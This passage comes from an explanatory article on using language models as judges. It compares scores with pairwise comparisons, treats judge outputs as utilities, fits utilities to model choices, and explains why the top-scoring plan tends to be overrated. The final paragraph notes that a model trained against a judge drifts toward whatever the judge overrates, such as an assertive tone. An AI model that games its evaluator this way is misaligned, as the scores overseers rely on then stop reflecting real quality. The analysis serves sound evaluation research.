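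Their remedy, PrePair, has the judge first critique each answer without seeing the other, then compare the two answers with both critiques in the prompt. This raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on misleading pairs from 68.0% to 78.1%, but GPT-4o gained almost nothing. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the same kind of critiques with both answers in view, its accuracy was only 68.7%, so most of its gain came from assessing each answer in isolation.

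PrePair can slightly reduce accuracy on ordinary answers. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o-mini fell from 67.2% to 64.1% and GPT-4 from 67.9% to 65.3%, while GPT-4o stayed at about 69.5%. The extra computation is modest when there are many comparisons, because the software can reuse each critique. Comparing the clinic's three plans in both orders would take three critiques and six comparisons.

### Differences that scores miss

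Supporters of comparisons can argue that scores resist distraction partly because they are too coarse to reflect many differences between answers, including real differences in quality. Landesberg tested this with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs of answers. Its scores from 0 to 100 tied on 59.8% of the pairs, while its comparisons tied on 3.9%. On the 3,662 pairs where the scores tied but the reference labels favoured one answer, the comparisons agreed with the labels 78.5% of the time, rather than the roughly half expected if GPT-5 couldn't tell the answers apart.

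When the judge picked the better answer of each pair by comparing the two directly, it captured 61.2% of the possible improvement over a random pick, against 21.1% when it scored them separately. Landesberg took the dataset's labels as given, so these figures don't directly measure agreement with people. The judge printed a single number for each score, and averaging over the probabilities it gave each possible score might have closed part of the gap, as it did for GPT-4o in tests by Wang, Zhang and Choi.

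Direct comparisons didn't keep this advantage on every task. When the judge chose the best of four answers by comparing every pair, comparisons did worse than scores for both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 once Landesberg accounted for the number of tokens used. Some judges' separate scores are also less coarse. On a sample of 500 prompts, separate scores from the newer GPT-5.2 captured 69.4% of the possible improvement in choosing among four answers, compared with 23.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores, so a team with a judge like GPT-5.2 has less to gain from direct comparisons.

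In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) takes the opposite view, that comparisons produce winners even when the differences between answers are weak or non-existent. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judged two good answers to each of 29 tasks, with 50 comparisons per task and 50 separate scores per answer. The two answers' average scores differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet the judges usually picked a winner when comparing them. On average, 13.6% of a task's comparisons went against its most common verdict.

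For about three tasks in ten, the judge gave the same verdict in all 50 comparisons, even though the order of the answers varied, so these results don't show that the winners were arbitrary. The judge might detect a small difference that its scores barely reflect, just as someone can reliably tell which of two sticks is longer without being able to measure either to the nearest millimetre. The answers also averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which left little room for the scores to differ. Without human preferences for comparison, it's unclear whether the consistent verdicts reflect a small but real difference or a stable bias.

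The experiment does show that one comparison of two good answers is weak evidence. Yagubyan found that it took a majority vote over 11 comparisons to match the verdict from all 50 with 95% probability on average. Part of the variation came from changes in the order of the answers, so a team that always shows both orders might need fewer comparisons.

Conflicts may also do little harm when the two answers are close in quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters*, a paper from September 2026, argues that the comparisons that contribute most to inconsistency measures often matter least for recovering a ranking, because they involve items of nearly equal quality. If plans A and B are almost equally good, the clinic loses little by choosing the wrong one. A high conflict ratio is more worrying when the human ratings of the two items are far apart.

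### Scoring by comparison with synthetic examples

The manager can't tell from a comparison whether either plan is acceptable. *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (Lawrence, Williamson and Shelton, 2025) describes a method that uses comparisons to produce a score, which could show this. The method compares each new text with five synthetic examples, one for each level from 1 to 5.

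To create the examples for a news summary, a language model first writes the worst and best possible summaries of the article on one quality, such as coherence. It then fills in the levels between them by writing summaries of intermediate quality. A judge compares the new summary with each example and gives probabilities for "Better", "Worse" and "Similar". The score is

score = Σᵢ i × [p(Better | i) − p(Worse | i)]

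where i is the level of the example. "Similar" adds nothing.

Suppose plan B is clearly better than the examples for levels 1, 2 and 3, similar to the one for level 4, and worse than the one for level 5. Its score is 1 + 2 + 3 − 5 = 1. Likewise, plans that match levels 1 to 5 score −14, −11, −6, 1 and 10. The steps between levels grow from 3 to 9, so a team has to convert the result to the original scale before applying the old cut-off. The levels also reflect the model's standards for plans. The clinic could tie them to the manager's standards by using real plans she has rated as the examples instead.

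The table shows the average rank correlation with human ratings when Llama 3 8B was the judge. PairS ranks texts by comparing them with each other.

| Method | News summaries | Dialogue | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval (probability-weighted scores) | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| PairS (direct comparisons) | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Synthetic examples | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.43 |

The hybrid did at least as well as G-Eval on all three tasks and better than PairS on two. With Mistral 7B, its lead over G-Eval shrank to 0.03 or less. On the summaries, the correlation was still 0.35 with two examples instead of five, and it was 0.38 with nine. Lawrence and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the gains may not hold for stronger judges.

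Whether the method saves calls depends on how many texts share a source. Scoring 100 summaries of one article takes 500 comparisons plus five examples for each quality, far fewer than the 9,900 calls needed to compare every pair in both orders. For the clinic's three plans, it would take 15 comparisons instead of six. The method still puts texts side by side, so an assertive plan might gain an unfair advantage over all five examples.

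### Choosing a format

Separate scores work better when a plan has to pass a threshold or meet requirements that the judge can check one by one. They are also safer in training, because a model that learns from comparisons may learn to sound confident instead of improving its answers. Comparisons are more useful for choosing between a few good drafts in a similar style, particularly if the judge's scores often tie. The judge should see the drafts in both orders and be allowed to declare a tie. When style varies and the differences are small, critiques followed by a comparison are worth testing.

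To resolve the clinic's conflict over plans A and B, the assistant should first repeat both the scoring and the comparison and average the results. If the scores are nearly equal and plan B keeps winning whichever plan is shown first, the comparison probably detected a difference that rounding hid in the scores. If plan A still leads by a full point, the assistant should have the judge critique each plan separately and check which criterion accounts for the gap. If the gap comes from a missed deadline, that is a good reason to follow the scores. If the critiques don't explain the conflict, the manager should decide.

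An experiment could test how much of separate scores' resistance to distraction comes from ties. It would use answer pairs with known human preferences, ranging from nearly equal to far apart, and rewrite the worse answer in each pair twice, once in a neutral tone and once in an assertive one. Current judges would evaluate every version using printed scores, probability-weighted scores, comparisons in both orders, and comparisons made after critiquing each answer separately. A tie would count as half a correct answer, and repeated runs would measure ordinary variation. If scores resist distraction only because they tie, probability-weighted scores should be misled about as often as comparisons. If seeing the answers together causes the problem, weighted scores should remain more accurate than comparisons after the assertive rewrite, and critiquing the answers separately first should recover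 most of the accuracy that comparisons lose. People should also judge the same pairs in both formats, because an assertive tone may sway the human preferences used as the standard.

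## Can the numbers be used as utilities?

The clinic's manager wrote her goal in words, and the assistant has to pursue it without knowing how each plan will turn out. Suppose the judge now scores possible outcomes from 0 to 10 on how well they meet the goal. Plan B, the gradual move, leads to an outcome that scores 6. Plan A, the single move on Thursday night, leads to an outcome that scores 9 if the transfer works and 2 if it fails, and success and failure are equally likely.

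Plan A's two scores average 5.5 against plan B's 6, so the assistant picks plan B. Squaring every score keeps the three outcomes in the same order, but plan A now averages (81 + 4) / 2 = 42.5 against plan B's 36, so the assistant picks plan A. The order of the outcomes alone gives no reason to prefer either calculation, as with averages of two criteria.

The scale therefore determines how much risk the assistant takes. It chooses plan A when the plan's chance of success exceeds 57% with the original scores, but only 42% with the squared scores.

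### What makes a number a utility

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when numbers can settle such choices. They considered preferences over gambles, each of which gives every outcome a stated probability. (A sure outcome is a gamble with a probability of 1.) For any gambles L, M and N, they set four conditions:

- Completeness: the manager prefers L to M, prefers M to L, or is indifferent between them.
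- Transitivity: if she likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, she likes L at least as much as N.
- Continuity: if she prefers L to M and M to N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good to her as M.
- Independence: if she prefers L to M, she also prefers a p chance of L to a p chance of M when both give her N otherwise, for any p above 0.

If her preferences meet all four, there is a function u for which she prefers L to M exactly when

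Σ P(x in L) u(x) > Σ P(x in M) u(x)

where the sums run over the outcomes x. The function is her utility, and the only changes that leave it just as good have the form u′ = au + b with a positive a. Utilities therefore form an interval scale in Stevens's sense, and the sizes of the differences matter as well as their order. If 2, 6 and 9 are utilities, the first gap is 4/7 of the whole range, and squaring breaks that proportion.

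The theorem also suggests a way to measure utility. The worst outcome gets a utility of 0 and the best gets 1. By continuity, there is a probability p at which the manager is indifferent between a middle outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The gamble's expected utility is p, so the middle outcome's utility is also p. If she would give up plan B's outcome only for at least an 80% chance that plan A works, plan B's outcome has a utility of 0.8. On a scale that keeps 2 and 9 at the ends, that is 2 + 7 × 0.8 = 7.6, so the judge's score of 6 would make the assistant take risks that she would refuse.

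### Why ordinary scores don't qualify

Rubric writers number the levels 1 to 5 in equal steps, usually without asking anyone which gambles they would accept. On the clinic's scale, moving from "misses both" to "meets one of the two" raises the score as much as moving from there to "meets both with time to spare". But the manager might accept a large risk for the first improvement and almost none for the second.

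Rubric scores also tend to mix value with risk. A judge that scores plan A as a whole may mark it down because the transfer could fail. If the software then multiplies that score by the chance of success, it counts the same risk twice. Utilities are assigned to outcomes, so the judge has to score "all records moved, no appointments cancelled" and "a day's records lost" separately, and the probabilities have to come from another source.

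The probabilities in a probability-weighted score describe which number the judge would write, not how likely each outcome is, so the score is not an expected utility, even though both are calculated by multiplying numbers by probabilities and adding the results. If a judge is equally likely to write a 2 or a 9 for one fully described outcome, the manager learns nothing from that about the chance that her records will disappear. Averaging also assumes that equal gaps between scores represent equal differences in utility, which may be false even if the judge's probabilities are perfect.

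A Bradley–Terry gap measures how reliably the judge picks one item over another. Suppose it picks a plan that finishes an hour early over an otherwise identical plan 99% of the time, and picks a working transfer over the loss of every record 99% of the time. Both gaps are 4.6 units, so on the fitted scale, saving an hour is worth as much as saving the clinic's entire archive. Adding other comparisons could make the gaps differ, but the method doesn't relate their sizes to the risks the manager would accept.

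### Putting gambles to the judge

Any of these scores might still be a utility, and a team can test that by giving the judge gambles. The prompt states the goal, describes plan B's outcome, and asks whether that outcome for certain would serve the goal better than a stated chance of plan A's success, with failure otherwise. The software varies the chance until the judge switches its choice. If the scores are utilities, with 2 for failure, 6 for plan B's outcome and 9 for plan A's success, the judge should switch at about 57%. The prompt should leave out the scores, because a judge that sees them can calculate the answer.

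With three outcomes, almost any switching point is consistent with some utility function. A fourth outcome makes the test harder to pass. Suppose the switching points give two middle outcomes utilities of 0.4 and 0.8. The judge should then be indifferent between the 0.4 outcome for certain and an even gamble between the worst outcome and the 0.8 one. If it switches only when the chance of the 0.8 outcome reaches 70%, no utility function fits all its answers.

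The test also needs agreed probabilities. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, a 2026 paper that infers a model's priorities from its clinical decisions, notes that different losses can explain the same choice if the model's beliefs differ. A judge that rejects plan A may give great weight to avoiding lost records, or it may expect the transfer to fail. The study therefore asks each model separately how likely the patient is to have the condition.

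Most published tests use money or other payoffs. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested models on all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and found that models that reason before answering met them more often. One such model, Qwen3-4B, chose between sure sums and gambles almost exactly by expected value, but it nearly always took a known 50% chance over an unknown one. When prompted to act afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. Its attitude to risk depended partly on the prompt, so a team that changes its judge's instructions should repeat the test.

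*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) offered models risky contracts and inferred each model's utility function from its decisions. The decisions were approximately rational given the models' own estimates of their chances of success, and utility always rose with profit. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025), however, Gemma-2-9B's choices among gambles with three outcomes matched neither expected utility nor cumulative prospect theory, a standard account of how people's choices depart from expected utility.

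Good results on decisions about money may not carry over to clinical decisions, because a reasoning model can multiply dollar amounts by probabilities, but losing a day of records has no stated dollar value.

Other tests cover conditions that are easier to meet. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models scored at or near the maximum on completeness, continuity and preferring more to less. They scored lowest on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding a third option leave the preference between the first two unchanged. (This is a different condition from independence in the theorem.) The continuity result means little, because *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that such conditions have no content for a finite set of options. The result on irrelevant alternatives matters more for the clinic, because its assistant may add a third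 draft at any time.

### Language models as reward and utility functions

Some systems already use a model's verdicts as utilities. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon and colleagues (2023) trained agents to play simple games and negotiate. The user described the desired behaviour or gave a few examples of it, a language model judged whether the agent had shown it, and software turned the answer into a reward of 1 or 0.

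A yes/no score avoids the spacing problem because there is no middle outcome to misplace. Any other pair of numbers in the same order is a positive linear transformation of 0 and 1. With 0 and 1, the expected reward is the probability of a "yes". But this scoring assumes that all successes are equally good and all failures equally bad. An agent trained on it would treat a cancelled appointment and a lost archive alike if both counted as a "no".

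*DeLLMa* (2024) asks for much more. The model lists the unknown states that matter, forecasts their probabilities and supplies a utility for each combination of action and state. The software then picks the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(θ) U(θ, a)

where a is the action and the sum runs over the states θ. For the clinic, the states might be a working transfer and a failed one. Keeping forecasts and utilities apart prevents the double counting described above, and the manager can see which number led to a decision and dispute it. But the formula uses the size of every utility, so it assumes an interval scale.

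### Fitting utilities to a model's own choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt to find utilities in language models. They wrote 500 short outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. For most experiments they asked each question ten times at a temperature of 1, and they showed each pair in both orders. They then fitted a Thurstone model in which every outcome has its own mean and variance. They chose new pairs whose fitted means were close and whose outcomes had few comparisons.

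Larger models made more consistent choices. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had clearer preferences, and for the largest models, the chance of a cycle among three outcomes (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) fell below 1%. The fitted means also predicted larger models' choices better. Simple classifiers could recover much of the same ranking from the models' internal activations.

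All of this requires only a ranking of outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues therefore added gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, and fitted a utility for each gamble from the model's comparisons. They compared this fitted utility with the expected utility of the gamble's outcomes, and the average gap shrank as models became more capable. The gap also shrank with capability when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" should match the expected utility over the possible winners.

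This is the right kind of test, because a model could rank outcomes with perfect consistency and still fail it. But a falling average error doesn't show that the fitted scale is accurate enough for decisions. When a model places an even gamble somewhere between its two outcomes, the error can be at most half the distance between them, so gambles on outcomes with similar utilities always have small errors. Reporting each error as a share of that distance would be more informative.

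The study's best-known result puts more weight on the spacing. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utilities of saving different numbers of lives:

U(N) = a ln N + b

From the curves, they reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. This ratio depends on how strongly the model's choices respond to the number of lives saved. To use invented figures, if a is 0.3 for both countries and b differs by 0.69, the curves imply a ratio of exp(0.69 / 0.3), or about 10. If a is 1, the same difference in b implies a ratio of about 2. A mild preference between countries can therefore produce an alarming exchange rate when the model's choices respond only weakly to the number of lives saved.

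### What the choices leave open

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested whether the forced choice created that preference. GPT-4o rated its preference between saving a person from one country and a person from another, for every pair of 11 countries in both orders. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no middle option, but chose "No preference" every time on a five-point scale that included it.

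The result shows that the ranking depends on the format. It doesn't prove that GPT-4o values all lives equally, since developers may have trained it to avoid ranking people, and it would then choose the neutral option even if its other choices implied a ranking. The study also averaged ratings instead of computing exchange rates. In practice, a judge should be able to report ties. If two outcomes are equally good for the manager's goal, a forced choice makes the fitting procedure account for a difference that the judge might not have reported otherwise.

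Mazeika and colleagues found that when models had no clear preference, they often chose "A" in both orders, or "B" in both, which averages to 50%. Averaging the orders gave much better predictions of choices left out of the fit, which the researchers take as strong evidence that models use a fixed letter to express indifference. But a plain position bias would also cancel out in the average and improve the predictions, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right. The four-point test also used both orders and still produced a ranking, so averaging doesn't always lead to a tie.

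The choices were also hypothetical. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the task they chose, such as answering one of two questions or starting one of two jobs. Several models had large position biases, so the study fitted a Bradley–Terry model with a separate term for position. More capable models again had stronger preferences and fewer circular ones. Nearly every model's favourite category was questions written to draw out the kind of text that models produce when they can write about anything. The fit typically gave a 97% chance of choosing the most popular category over the least popular. These results make it harder to dismiss the earlier findings as an effect of imaginary choices, but the study had no gambles, so it supports a stable order and not a utility.

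Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether a model will work harder for an outcome it ranks highly. They fitted utilities for seven models in four areas: religions, animal species, countries and policies. On average, the utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit, and the figure was at least 88.9% for every combination of model and area.

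Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. One version of the prompt named an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking, and the other named one from the bottom third. Three language-model judges compared the two resulting texts without seeing the promise. The table shows how often the text written for the top-third outcome won, excluding ties.

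| Comparison | Share of wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| Urging the model to do its best against no such urging | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

The other rows make the first one informative. They show that the models could write better or worse on these tasks, that the judges could tell the difference, and that a promised consequence could change the writing when it was harmful. Larger gaps in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing the essays. The interval still allows a small effect, and the study didn't include the most advanced models. A model might also treat the sponsor as fictional, in which case the promised outcome wouldn't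 affect how well it writes. Even so, utilities that predicted one kind of choice very accurately didn't predict behaviour in another setting. A team that fits utilities to "A or B" answers should therefore test those utilities on the decisions it wants the assistant to make.

### Whose utilities the clinic needs

These studies mostly measured what models prefer when nobody tells them what to value. The clinic's judge instead has to assess outcomes against the manager's goal, and it could score medical records well without having any preference about them. The failure of fitted utilities as incentives doesn't count against such a judge, because the clinic needs accurate scores from it, not extra effort. Likewise, coherent preferences about kayaks and asteroids are not evidence that the judge can weigh a cancelled appointment against a missed deadline as the manager would.

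The prompt can change whose preferences the numbers describe. When Mazeika and colleagues asked a model to answer as particular politicians, the fitted utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. A judge told to apply the clinic's goal could likewise give consistent answers that differ from the model's default ones, and only the manager can say whether they match her own.

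She could do so with a few gambles. The clinic might describe six outcomes, ask her how likely the best outcome would have to be for her to give up each middle one, and put the same questions to the judge. If the two sets of answers agree, the judge can place new outcomes between the old ones. If they differ by a consistent amount, a calibration map can correct them. This takes far less of her time than rating plans for every decision. People can answer such questions inconsistently, so she should answer each one twice.

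A goal such as "Move all records by Friday without cancelling any appointments" doesn't specify how much risk of cancelling an appointment is acceptable. If a judge returns a precise utility anyway, the judge has supplied that tolerance itself, and the assistant should ask the person who set the goal before acting on the score.

### Why the highest score is usually too high

Even when the scale is correct, the highest score tends to overestimate the quality of the plan it belongs to. Suppose the assistant drafts 100 equally good plans, and the judge's scores contain independent, normally distributed noise. Each plan's score is correct on average, but the assistant carries out the plan with the highest score, which ranked first only because of noise. The table shows how far that score exceeds the plan's true quality on average, in standard deviations of the noise.

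| Number of equally good plans | Average overrating of the winner |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

If all 100 plans deserve a 3 out of 5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest-scoring one gets about 4.25. A single plan would reach the clinic's pass mark of 4 by luck only 2.3% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the 100 does is 90%, so a pass is weaker evidence that a plan is good when the plan was picked from many.

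When the plans really differ, choosing the highest score still helps, though less than the scores suggest. Let τ be the standard deviation of true quality, σ that of the noise, and m the entry in the table for the number of plans. If quality is also normally distributed, the winner is on average better than a typical plan by

m × τ² / √(τ² + σ²)

while its score is higher by m × √(τ² + σ²). With τ and σ both at 0.5 and 100 plans, the winner scores about 1.8 points above the average and is really 0.9 points better. The assistant should still choose it, but should halve the apparent advantage before comparing it with the cost of a week's overtime or entering it into a gamble.

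The same formula gives the share of the possible improvement that a judge captures. Perfect selection would gain m × τ, so the share is τ / √(τ² + σ²), which is the correlation between the scores and true quality. In Landesberg's test of GPT-5, that correlation was 0.27 within a prompt, which implies a share of 27%, but the judge captured 21%. Tied scores may account for some of the difference.

The problem is worse when some plans' scores are noisier than others. If 50 detailed plans have scores with a standard deviation of 0.1 and 50 equally good but vague plans have scores with a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest-scoring plan will almost always be a vague one.

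Scoring the winner again with the same judge removes the luck of a single run, because the new score was not used to select the winner. It does not remove an error that the judge repeats every time, so a score from a different judge, or from the manager, is a better check.

Training against a judge repeats the selection many times, and the errors stop being independent. A model that scores higher with an assertive tone will use that tone more, so its answers move towards whatever the judge overrates. Tripathi and colleagues found separate scores harder to sway than comparisons, but tone sometimes swayed separate scores too, and a model in training makes thousands of attempts that could trigger such errors. A calibration map fitted before training may be inaccurate for the new style, so the team needs new human ratings of the trained model's answers as training goes on.
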